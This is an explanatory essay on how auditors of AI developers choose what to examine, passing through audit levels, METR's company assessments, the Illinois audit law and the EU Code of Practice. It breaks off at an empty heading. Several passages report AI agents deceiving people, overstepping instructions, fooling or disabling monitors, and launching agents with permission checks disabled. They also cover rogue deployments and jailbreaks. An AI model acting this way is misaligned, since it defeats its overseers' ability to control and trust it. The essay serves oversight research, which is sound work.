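# Choosing what to audit inside an AI developer: the company, the model, the control, or the team and deployment

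## What an auditor has to choose, and why AI developers make it hard

In a safety audit of an AI developer, people who do not run the company's safeguards check whether those safeguards exist and work. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large general-purpose models and use them in many products and internal tools, so no auditor can examine everything. Every audit therefore covers only part of the company, such as a model, a product, a safeguard or a team. How far its conclusions apply depends on which part was chosen and how.

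Suppose auditors spend two months on a developer's public chatbot. They find that filters stop most dangerous requests, that staff review flagged conversations within hours, and that a committee approved each release. Engineers at the same company also use an agent, a program that lets the same model take actions such as editing files and running code. The agent can write to the company's code repositories, nobody reads its logs unless something breaks, and the team that built it approved its permissions. The audit report is accurate about the chatbot, but a board member would be wrong to read it as a verdict on the whole company.

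The case is invented, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the most advanced developers, describes the same pattern. Developers keep internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and a favourable finding about the flagship can mislead anyone who treats it as typical. The paper calls this an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion about the whole drawn from a partial or simplified unit.

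### Audits and model evaluations

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation operating it, and "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated amount of computing power. The audits they propose do both. Their purpose is assurance, which *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) defines as evidence-backed statements that a company's governance, risk management and controls are effective. An auditor compares something with criteria fixed in advance, as an accounting firm compares a company's accounts with an accounting standard (Schuett, 2023, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*).

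A model evaluation is narrower. Testers might give a model a set of hacking tasks and report how many it completes. The score doesn't show whether the company acted on the result, whether customers use the version the testers had, or whether some employees can use a version without filters. An auditor could check all of that, and could also audit the evaluation itself. Gomez and colleagues cite one such case, in which METR, an independent research organisation, reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether outsiders could retrain its model gpt-oss-120b to reach dangerous levels of capability. METR worked from documents about the method, without access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and its conclusions covered only the method.

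The boundary is blurred in practice. Schuett counts METR as an auditor because it runs task-based tests on models, but notes that METR considers itself a research organisation. Brundage and colleagues write that, as of December 2025, outside assessments still mostly covered technical systems, often only models, and seldom how the company behind them worked.

Auditors also state how sure they are. Professional standards distinguish reasonable assurance, which requires sufficient and appropriate evidence, from limited assurance, which rests on less evidence. Gomez and colleagues stress that an auditor without access to some minimum of documents, interviews and technical records can honestly offer no more than limited assurance.

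### Who checks whom, and who reads the result

Most large companies divide the work of managing risk according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, maintains. The IIA's *Statements of Position* include a revision of the model, published on 8 July 2026, that has company boards as its main audience. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, sets out the division of labour:

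- **Operating teams (first line)** own the risks of their daily work and run the controls.
- **Risk and compliance staff (second line)** supply expertise, monitor the operating teams and challenge them.
- **Internal audit (third line)** gives independent assurance and advice, reports to the board, and takes no management decisions.

"Internal audit" here means a standing function that reports directly to the board, though people outside corporate governance often use the phrase for any check a company performs on itself. Schuett explains that boards want such a function because non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. The chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells the board how much to trust that report.

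The operating teams are the part of the three lines of defense model most relevant to choosing what to audit. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) suggests that the lowest level of responsibility for risk might lie with the managers of individual AI products in a large technology company, and with the senior researchers who lead individual projects in a smaller laboratory. The people who apply safety practices day to day would then already be divided by product or project before an auditor arrives. Schuett also reports a long-standing criticism of the model, that risk and compliance staff may not notice that they see only what the operating teams choose to show them.

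There is little evidence that the three lines model reduces risk. Schuett found no high-quality studies of the model as a whole. Some research covers internal audit alone, including a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, which compared audited and unaudited business units inside the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. The sample was small and the survey measured perceptions, so it lends only modest support.

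It is hard to tell from outside whether AI developers have an internal audit function. In a 2024 version of his article on internal audit, Schuett wrote, based on public information, that the leading developers did not seem to have set one up, but that observation is now about two years old. The big technology companies do appear to have one, judging by Microsoft and Alphabet filings cited in the 2022 article. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also encourages companies to take on this kind of work. As Gomez and colleagues describe it, commitment 8 requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing their own risk processes and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Signatories can choose who does the assessing.

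Internal auditors report to management and the board, and later check whether the responsible team has fixed each weakness. For external audits, Brundage and colleagues propose that boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version. A customer or journalist may then be unable to tell which parts of the company the auditors visited, unless the summary lists them.

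Several assurance providers may also examine different parts of one company. For example, an outside laboratory might test the model, a security firm might certify the servers, and internal auditors might review the release committee, while nobody examines the engineers' agent. The IIA's standards require the head of internal audit to coordinate with the other providers to expose such gaps. *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), from the IIA's newsletter for directors, Tone at the Top, cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals. Sixty per cent of organisations had not started this kind of coordination or were in its early stages, and 9% of respondents called their organisation's effort mature. The survey covered organisations in general, so it is limited evidence about AI developers.

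### A rule on paper and a rule in use

A control is any measure that prevents, detects or limits a harm, such as a filter, an access rule or a release decision. Auditors assess both its design effectiveness (whether it would work if everyone followed it) and its operating effectiveness (whether people follow it and it works in practice).

Gomez and colleagues use a made-up audit finding to illustrate a failure of design. A company's standard retention rule deleted conversation logs before investigators could use them to reconstruct an incident. The rule worked as written, but it did not suit incident investigations. Equifax, the American credit-reporting company, had the opposite problem in 2017. It had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers exploited them.

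An auditor can judge a control's design largely from procedures and system documentation. Judging its operation takes interviews, walkthroughs and incident records, which can reveal where a team has bypassed or reinterpreted a rule under pressure. A company-wide logging rule has one design, which an auditor can read once, but its operation can differ in every team that is supposed to follow it. Good logging by the chatbot team is weak evidence that the engineers' agent is logged well, so the auditor has to choose which teams to examine.

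### What a developer contains

A deployment unit is the smallest thing in which an auditor could find a complete set of safety practices. It consists of one configuration of a model in use, together with its safeguards, its users and the team responsible for it. Internal tools and test environments count. A model alone is not enough, because much of what determines risk is outside it. Brundage and colleagues list settings that can change while the model stays the same, including its standing instructions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the tools it can call, its memory, its rate limits and the thresholds that trigger monitoring. The chatbot and the agent in the opening case have the same weights but differ in almost every other respect.

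A developer holds much more than deployments in the ordinary sense. Brundage and colleagues mention intermediate versions, research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for single customers, and weights transferred to a customer-controlled data centre. Practice can also diverge when a developer sells through cloud companies or uses contractors for testing.

| Unit | Safeguards and logging | Access | Approval and staff |
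|---|---|---|---|
| Base models and checkpoints (saved states from training) | May lack refusal training and filters; logs may cover file access only | Researchers who can reach the weights | A research lead may decide, with no release review |
| Consumer apps | Filters, standing instructions and conversation monitoring | Anyone with an account | Formal release decision; product and safety staff |
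| Programming interfaces, through which other firms' software calls the model | Customers add their own instructions and tools; contracts may limit how long logs last | Paying developers, within rate limits | Release decision, plus account checks by platform staff |
| Versions sold through cloud partners | The partner may run its own filters and hold the logs | The partner's customers | Two companies share the decisions and the staffing |
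| Custom versions for governments or firms | Guardrails may differ; the developer may see little of the use | The customer's chosen users | Contract terms; a dedicated account team |
| Internal coding and research agents | May run without the public filters; logs may stay with one team | Employees, with broad permissions over company systems | The team that built the agent may approve it |
| Training runs | Safeguards may be unfinished; logs may track progress more than behaviour | Staff with access to the computing cluster | A decision to allocate computing power; research staff |
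| Test environments run by contractors | Testers may switch filters off to measure raw capability; the contractor may hold the logs | The contractor's employees | Contract terms; the contractor's own supervisors |

These differences may not exist at a given developer, which could hold all eight to one standard. Whether companies do this is an empirical question.

Even listing the units that could be audited is harder at an AI developer than at a company with fixed branches or factories. Many of them are secret. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders may not know about an unannounced training run or an internal deployment. This is one reason they want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing hardware, since computing power that nobody can account for may mean that the company has lost track of some of its activities or is hiding them. The boundaries between units are also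 unclear, so a programming interface with ten optional tools could count as one unit or many. Staff and structure also change. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and warn that new teams formed during such growth may depart from established processes well before the next scheduled audit.

### Three decisions that people tend to merge

"What did the auditors audit?" sounds like one question, and the answer usually runs three decisions together.

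- **The unit** is the kind of thing that the auditors examine and draw a conclusion about: a company, a model, a control, or a team and its deployment.
- **The selection** is which units of that kind they look at, and who picks them.
- **The scope of the conclusion** is how far beyond the examined units the auditors let their statement reach, and for what period.

In the opening case, the unit was a deployment. The auditors selected the chatbot, perhaps because it has the most users or because the company offered it. Either reason was acceptable as long as the conclusion applied only to the chatbot, in the configuration they tested, during those two months. The mistake arose when a reader assumed that the conclusion covered more than that. A different selection would have revealed the agent. Stating the conclusion more narrowly would have avoided misleading anyone, although the agent would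 still have gone unexamined.

Financial auditors openly draw conclusions about more than they test. Under *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the American regulator of company auditors, they test how individual controls operate and use the results to support an opinion about the company's financial-reporting controls as a whole at the end of its financial year. Going from individual tests to a broader opinion needs a justification, and much of the disagreement about auditing AI developers is about that justification.

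*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, helps separate these decisions by sorting assessments on two scales, scope of inquiry and degree of independence. Scope is how broad an assessment's questions are. An exploratory assessment, the broadest kind, looks for any harm a system might cause. A structured assessment works through a defined list of harms, a focused one examines a single harm or procedural requirement, and a specific one applies a set metric or benchmark. Independence ranges from a company assessing itself to outsiders who face no constraint on what they ask or how they describe their findings. Scope and independence can vary somewhat separately.

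The breadth of an inquiry is separate from the size of the unit being audited. Auditors can search for every conceivable harm in a single chatbot, or run one narrow test on every deployment a company has. Independence, however, bears directly on selection, because Bogen counts control over which systems an inquiry includes as part of independence. An outside firm that examines only the deployments the developer put forward is less independent than its outside status suggests.

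There are four positions on which unit to audit. One is to audit the company as a whole and interpret each finding about a part in relation to the whole. Another is to audit each model and repeat the audit at each release. Auditors who work by control start from an audit universe, the full list of things in the company that they could examine, and pick the controls on which the most serious risks depend. Auditors who work by team or deployment examine how people apply the safeguards in each place where they use a model.

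## The case for auditing the company as a whole

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest argument for treating the company as the unit of audit. They argue that auditors should relate each finding about a part of the company to the whole, because no single system accounts for all of a company's impact. They accept that auditors will often spend their time on one model or process, and that some audits will cover nothing else.

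Proponents of company-wide audits give several reasons to expect audits of individual parts to mislead in the AI industry. Risk depends on how a developer's internal processes, AI systems and other technology interact. Many of the relevant systems and decisions are secret and change quickly. Auditors also tend to examine whatever is easiest, often without meaning to, and may miss the riskiest part of the company.

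### Four kinds of abstraction error

Brundage and colleagues call it portfolio blindness when auditors examine the most visible or best-behaved system and miss a riskier one. The invented case of the chatbot and the engineers' agent is an example. Auditors could also miss a model that a developer has adapted for one customer and installed in that customer's own data centre, where the filters on the public product may not apply.

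Configuration drift makes a finding out of date when engineers change the settings around a model. They might replace one safety classifier (a program that flags dangerous inputs or outputs) with another. They might also change the rules that route requests to different models, for only some users or at certain times of day, so that auditors who test in the morning reach a different model from the one evening users get. Brundage and colleagues also count it as configuration drift when auditors use a test copy of the system without establishing that it matches the one customers use.

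Safe components can also form an unsafe system. A model may refuse a harmful request in a single chat but help with the same project when a program splits the work into small steps, each harmless in isolation, and passes the results from one tool to the next. Auditing the model alone can also overstate the risk, because a model with dangerous abilities, or a tendency to deceive its users, may pose little risk behind strong controls.

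A developer can have strong product security but weak internal security. It might check every customer's identity, limit the rate of requests and watch for abuse, yet leave the servers that store its model weights relatively exposed. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the public safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier developers, and that there are probably similar cases the public doesn't know about.

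Those thefts are the only real incidents they cite for the four errors. They don't describe an audit that had missed the weakness beforehand. They write that abstraction errors are not rare, but don't estimate how often these errors happen. Their argument rests mostly on how developers are structured and on lessons from older industries such as aviation, where analyzing a whole system gives better evidence for safety decisions than analyzing its components alone.

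Of the four errors, unsafe assemblies and mismatched security give the stronger grounds for auditing the company as a whole. Portfolio blindness and configuration drift are failures of coverage, and auditors could reduce both by examining more deployments, more often, without treating the company as a unit. Unsafe assemblies and mismatched security are harder to catch that way because the danger lies in how the parts connect.

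### Models, hardware and governance

Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to combine three kinds of evidence. The first is about models and systems, including the classifiers and standing instructions around a model and security measures such as user authentication. The second is about how much computing hardware the company has, how well it protects that hardware, and how it divides it between projects. The third is about governance, which covers who decides on training and release, how the company responds to incidents, whether responsibilities are clear, and how seriously staff take safety.

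Each kind of evidence helps auditors interpret the others. Unexplained computing power can lead auditors to ask about undisclosed projects. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and what that person stood to gain from it, helps auditors decide how far to trust it. If the company has no policy on internal deployments, or staff describe corner-cutting in a particular area, auditors have reason to look more closely there.

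A company-level audit could find a local weakness this way without visiting every team. In the chatbot case, auditors who asked for the rules on internal tools might have found none, and then asked which tools existed. Hardware records would help less, because an agent with permission to change the company's code may use too little computing power to stand out in them.

An audit of the whole company needs several kinds of expertise and more than one timetable. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor coordinate specialist subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole result. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A training run, a release or an incident would trigger its own review, and automated monitoring would track settings that can change daily. Auditors would list the conditions each conclusion depends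 on, such as the model version and its safety configuration. If those conditions changed, the conclusion would lapse or drop to a lower level of assurance.

There is no standard method yet for combining all this into one judgement about a company. Engineers in some industries write a safety case, which sets out their reasons and evidence for believing that a system is acceptably safe. Brundage and colleagues call for research on something similar for a whole developer, which they call an organizational safety and security case. Until one exists, they ask auditors to list the assumptions they make in treating what they examined as representative of the company.

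### Four levels of assurance

Auditors can examine a company thoroughly or superficially, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit supports.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, including its written reasoning; safety classifiers on or off; some internal documents and key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documentation; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; intentional concealment |
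| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; staff across several functions | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems in unsampled systems or processes; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
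| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; significant safety gaps; undisclosed major training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware suppliers |
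| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; several independent audit teams; short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and secret systems without safeguards | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Auditors may also comment on the company's procedures, but only as the company applied them to the audited system, so these comments give little confidence about internal deployments or other products. Brundage and colleagues make an exception for a company that does almost nothing besides develop that system.

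At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, compare release records with the written procedure, and interview staff about how decisions are made in practice. They also use statistical signatures of a model's behaviour to confirm that the model they tested is the one the company deployed, which rules out some kinds of configuration drift. A typical conclusion would be that the company's capability tests were reproducible and that it followed its release procedure for a particular deployment.

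The two upper levels address dishonesty as well as error. An AAL-3 auditor sees major training runs and deployments as they happen, and someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues say a very sceptical reader would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. They designed AAL-4 for purposes such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume the other might cheat.

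Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical in the first half of the year if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. They thought that with significant investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, though they marked both dates as uncertain.

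### Weaknesses in places nobody sampled

By this account, an audit at either of the two recommended levels can miss a serious weakness in one part of a company. An AAL-1 audit of the chatbot wouldn't cover the engineers' agent. An AAL-2 audit might, but only if the sample included the agent. Otherwise, the auditors would be relying on the assumption, which Brundage and colleagues state openly, that the sampled areas are representative of the rest.

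That assumption is weakest where teams differ most. If one team has quietly dropped a company-wide rule, auditors learn about it only by examining that team or hearing about it from someone else, and their chance of examining it depends on how many teams they sample and how they choose them. A company-wide conclusion at AAL-2 therefore relies partly on an assumption about how uniform the company is.

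Brundage and colleagues would address this by raising the level of assurance. At AAL-3, all of a company's activities are presumed to be in scope, so the company can't confine the audit to its chatbot, and continuous monitoring lets auditors observe far more than they could in person. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors at any level to be free to adjust the scope during an audit, since important problems may emerge only then. An AAL-2 auditor who heard about the agent in an interview could then investigate it.

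This answers the objection in principle, but AAL-3 audits don't exist yet, and the proposal itself calls them at least very difficult today. Even with authority to examine anything, a team auditing a large developer would have to decide which logs to read closely and which staff to interview first, and automated monitoring can cover only the systems connected to it. AAL-3 would make a local weakness much harder to hide, but auditors would still need a good way to decide where to look.

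### METR's assessment of four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the closest thing so far to a company-level assessment. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR describes the assessment as based on entities rather than models, and designed it to be repeated periodically rather than tied to public releases. Three METR employees helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the two publications aren't entirely independent support for auditing the company as a whole.

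Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. The companies also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public details could be published, and then wrote the public report.

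METR assessed a single risk, which it calls a rogue deployment, meaning a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It asked whether the companies' internal agents had the means to start one, whether they might try, and whether the safeguards would stop them. The assessment therefore covered each company as a whole, but only for this one risk. A company could do well and still have poor protection against customers who misuse its products.

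METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort by the company to shut it down. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

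The findings on monitoring matter most for choosing what to audit. METR found that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. In the closest examination, a METR researcher spent several weeks at Anthropic with access to internal systems, acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR judged that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. An Anthropic employee had started the exercise separately from the wider assessment.

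METR's executive summary doesn't separate these results by team or deployment. It draws conclusions about internal agents in general, and METR writes that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Readers learn that monitoring was uneven, but can't tell whether the weak spots belonged to one company, one research group's agents, or a type of tool that all four companies used. The private reports may have been more specific. The choice of models may also have excluded less capable agents with wide permissions, since these would not be among a company's most capable models.

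METR is open about the pilot's limits. A company could withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could redact or anonymise details about themselves, and METR disclosed this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected its choices. However, the companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although some developers have given it free access to their models.

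The pilot has features of more than one assurance level. Access to chains of thought is typical of AAL-1, and much of the evidence about internal use came from the companies themselves. But METR looked beyond any one system, which AAL-1 audits generally don't do. METR says that this breadth, together with deeper access, let it state a limit on the risk without caveats that its earlier work needed. It also considers periodic company assessments much more promising for risks from misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people didn't intend) than assessments of one model at its public release. METR is judging its own method after one trial, but its reasoning is sound for this risk, because agents inside a company can cause harm before any release.

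Two later reviews of sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much the depth of work at a single company can vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the report's internal version and call their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone told only that METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk report couldn't know how much checking that involved.

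### What Illinois will require

METR's work has depended on companies agreeing to take part, but Illinois will require the largest developers to have an independent audit every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), no other state had required such an audit. The bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

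The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places the audit duty on the company. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A developer's first audit is due from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the audit's result.

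The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act. That section requires a developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must cover internal use and the governance that puts its rules into practice. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The audit can therefore cover engineers' agents that run on a frontier model.

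How closely the auditor can examine those agents depends partly on the company's own framework. The Act lists the subjects a framework must address but leaves most of the commitments to the developer. If the company promises to monitor every internal agent, the auditor can report an unmonitored one as a breach. But an unmonitored agent may break no rule if the company promises only that senior staff will review internal risks from time to time.

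The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any "material deviations" and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail. The Act's only example is whether the company has designated senior people to be responsible for implementation and given them enough power. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes this part as an assessment of internal controls and governance processes. An auditor could do much of that work at the company's headquarters.

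The Act doesn't define a material deviation, so auditors could defend different readings of the text. Suppose nine teams follow the framework and a tenth doesn't. One auditor might report the tenth team's lapse because that team has access to the model weights. Another might decide that the company substantially complied and that the lapse was too small to report.

The audit clause doesn't require auditors to cover each team, product or deployment, and it sets no minimum sample. The Illinois General Assembly instead told auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria existed for auditing frontier AI, so for now the instruction does little to establish what an audit must cover. The Act also entitles auditors to all "materials" reasonably necessary for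 their work, but it doesn't expressly mention staff interviews or direct testing of models. Auditors would need these to find out how different teams apply a rule.

The auditor must describe the audit's methodology and the nature of the information reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy, with any redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If the methodology section lists the teams and deployments the auditor examined, and the developer does not redact the list, outsiders can see which parts of the company the conclusion is based on.

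## The case for auditing each model at each release

An audit's scope is easier to define for a single model than for a whole company. Auditors examine one set of weights, report what it can do and how well its safeguards hold, and repeat the audit when the developer releases the next model.

One argument for auditing each model at each release is that it examines the source of the danger directly. If a model can't plan a serious cyberattack, a product that relies on it for the planning can't either, however careless the team in charge. Gomez and colleagues consider this directness the main advantage of model-level audits. Auditors who look only at a company's monitoring can learn whether it would notice a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards), but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

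Findings about a model also apply to the products built on it. A chatbot, a programming interface and an engineers' agent may share the same weights, so an auditor can learn something about all three from one good test of the weights. If the developer retrains the model after a bad result, every product that adopts the new version benefits.

Release is a natural time to audit a model. Executives need evidence to decide whether to release it, and they can still delay. After release, they would have to withdraw a product that customers rely on, and a developer can't recall published weights. Many developers already have outsiders test models before release, so Gomez and colleagues expect that model-level audits would add less cost and disruption than if companies were starting from nothing.

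### Fast decay, scarce experts and delayed releases

In a model-level audit, as Gomez and colleagues describe it, auditors ask whether the developer's tests of dangerous capabilities reflect how the model really behaves. They also ask whether classifiers block harmful outputs when someone tries to get past them, and whether training has constrained the dangerous capabilities.

Gomez and colleagues rate audits of individual models as the most expensive kind, the quickest to go out of date and the most disruptive to releases. They rate audits of logging, access rules and incident response as medium on all three counts, and audits of governance as low. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Model audits require AI safety specialists, who are scarce, along with secure access to the model and repeated testing. New jailbreaks and prompting methods can make a finding out of date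 even if the developer changes nothing. Because the audit is part of the release process, a failed or inconclusive test can delay the launch.

Fast decay is a reason to audit models several times a year, but each round takes more time from the specialists and from the developer's safety staff, who have to answer questions and produce documents. Gomez and colleagues add that auditing early models may be infeasible while the developer is still changing them rapidly. A model-level audit also does nothing to stop someone from stealing the weights.

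### The model report in the EU's Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, makes the model the unit of assessment. It applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

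A signatory must write a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts such a model on the market. The signatory sends the report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, normally by the day of release. The report explains why the signatory considers the model's risks acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It also describes the signatory's safeguards and gives the results of its evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

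For risk assessment, the Code generally defines a model as all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. "Use" includes the developer's own use, so the report could cover an agent that the developer's engineers run without the public filters. But the deadline for the report depends on the model going on the market, so a model that a company keeps for internal work might never need a report.

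Signatories must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their justification, such as further training, access to new tools, a material change in how people use the model, or a serious incident. Before putting a deliberately changed model on the market, they must finish the new assessment and the updated report. They must also send an update for their most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when they will release a more capable model in less than a month.

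The Code of Practice requires outside evaluators as well as the company's own, with two exceptions. A company may go without them if it searched early and couldn't find qualified ones, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It may also go without them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To claim this for a given risk, the company must meet three conditions:

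- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- It knows of no other difference, including in safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

The earlier model must normally have had the full assessment itself, but a model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference without one, as long as the company has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If the reference model later stops qualifying, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. For these comparisons, "model" means a single version, so a company could compare the public versions of two models and learn little about the internal agents that run on them.

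Judging a new model by comparison with an older one saves effort, but the new judgement depends on the old one remaining sound. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, makes this kind of comparison, though it may not be a formal claim under the Code. It reports that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. In August, after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic raised its overall assessment of that risk from very low to low. Anyone relying on the July comparison would have had to revisit it within weeks.

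### What a system card covers

A system card is a document describing a new model's tests, safeguards and known problems. It gives auditors useful evidence of what the developer says it tested, but the developer chooses what to include.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. The two names refer to identical weights. Fable is the general-access version, with extra safeguards that block risky work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users, and it also powers Claude Security, a product that scans business customers' code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested different configurations for different purposes:

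| Subject | Configuration tested | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expert attempts to plan chemical or biological attacks | Generally an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot without the usual safeguards | Refusals would make the model look less capable |
| Automated tests related to novel biological weapons | Final version of Mythos 5.1 | To compare the model with specialists and specialist tools |
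| Hacking ability | Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off | To measure the underlying ability |
| Hacking ability of Fable 5.1 | No results reported | Classifiers intercept these requests, and on most interfaces the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead |

These choices are reasonable, but they leave questions for an auditor to resolve. If Opus 4.8 takes over on most interfaces, the auditor would want to know which interfaces are the exceptions and what happens there. Anthropic's wording is also inconsistent. It describes Mythos 5.1 as having more permissive safeguards in one place and no safeguards in another. It also states that all the evaluations in its section on catastrophic risk used the final snapshot, then explains that several of the biology scores came from an earlier one.

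A system card accompanies a release, so it isn't designed to cover models that the company doesn't release. In its August 2026 risk report, which covers all its models at a given date, Anthropic mentions two that it has no plans to release publicly. An auditor who worked only from system cards could miss them.

Anthropic reports that its monitoring of internal use caught rare cases in which the new model, Mythos 5.1, worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks (code that checks whether an action is allowed). In very rare cases, it launched additional agents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic puts these events at fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and says the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue a goal of its own. An auditor can't tell from that overall rate whether the cases came from many teams or mostly from one with faulty hooks.

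Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. METR, one of the outside testers, had access to the model for 10 business days and also drew on benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. Under the Code of Practice, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations, including design and analysis. The cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 are 39 days apart, so at that pace a four-week evaluation of each release would take up most of the gap.

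Anthropic also revises its cards after release. Anthropic (2026) revised the card for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, partly because it had replaced a safeguard on using the model to develop other advanced AI models. Anthropic explained that such requests trigger a switch to an Opus model under the new safeguard. It also removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the old safeguard. An auditor who used the first edition after these changes would have had an outdated description of the configuration.

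### Auditing a single safety argument

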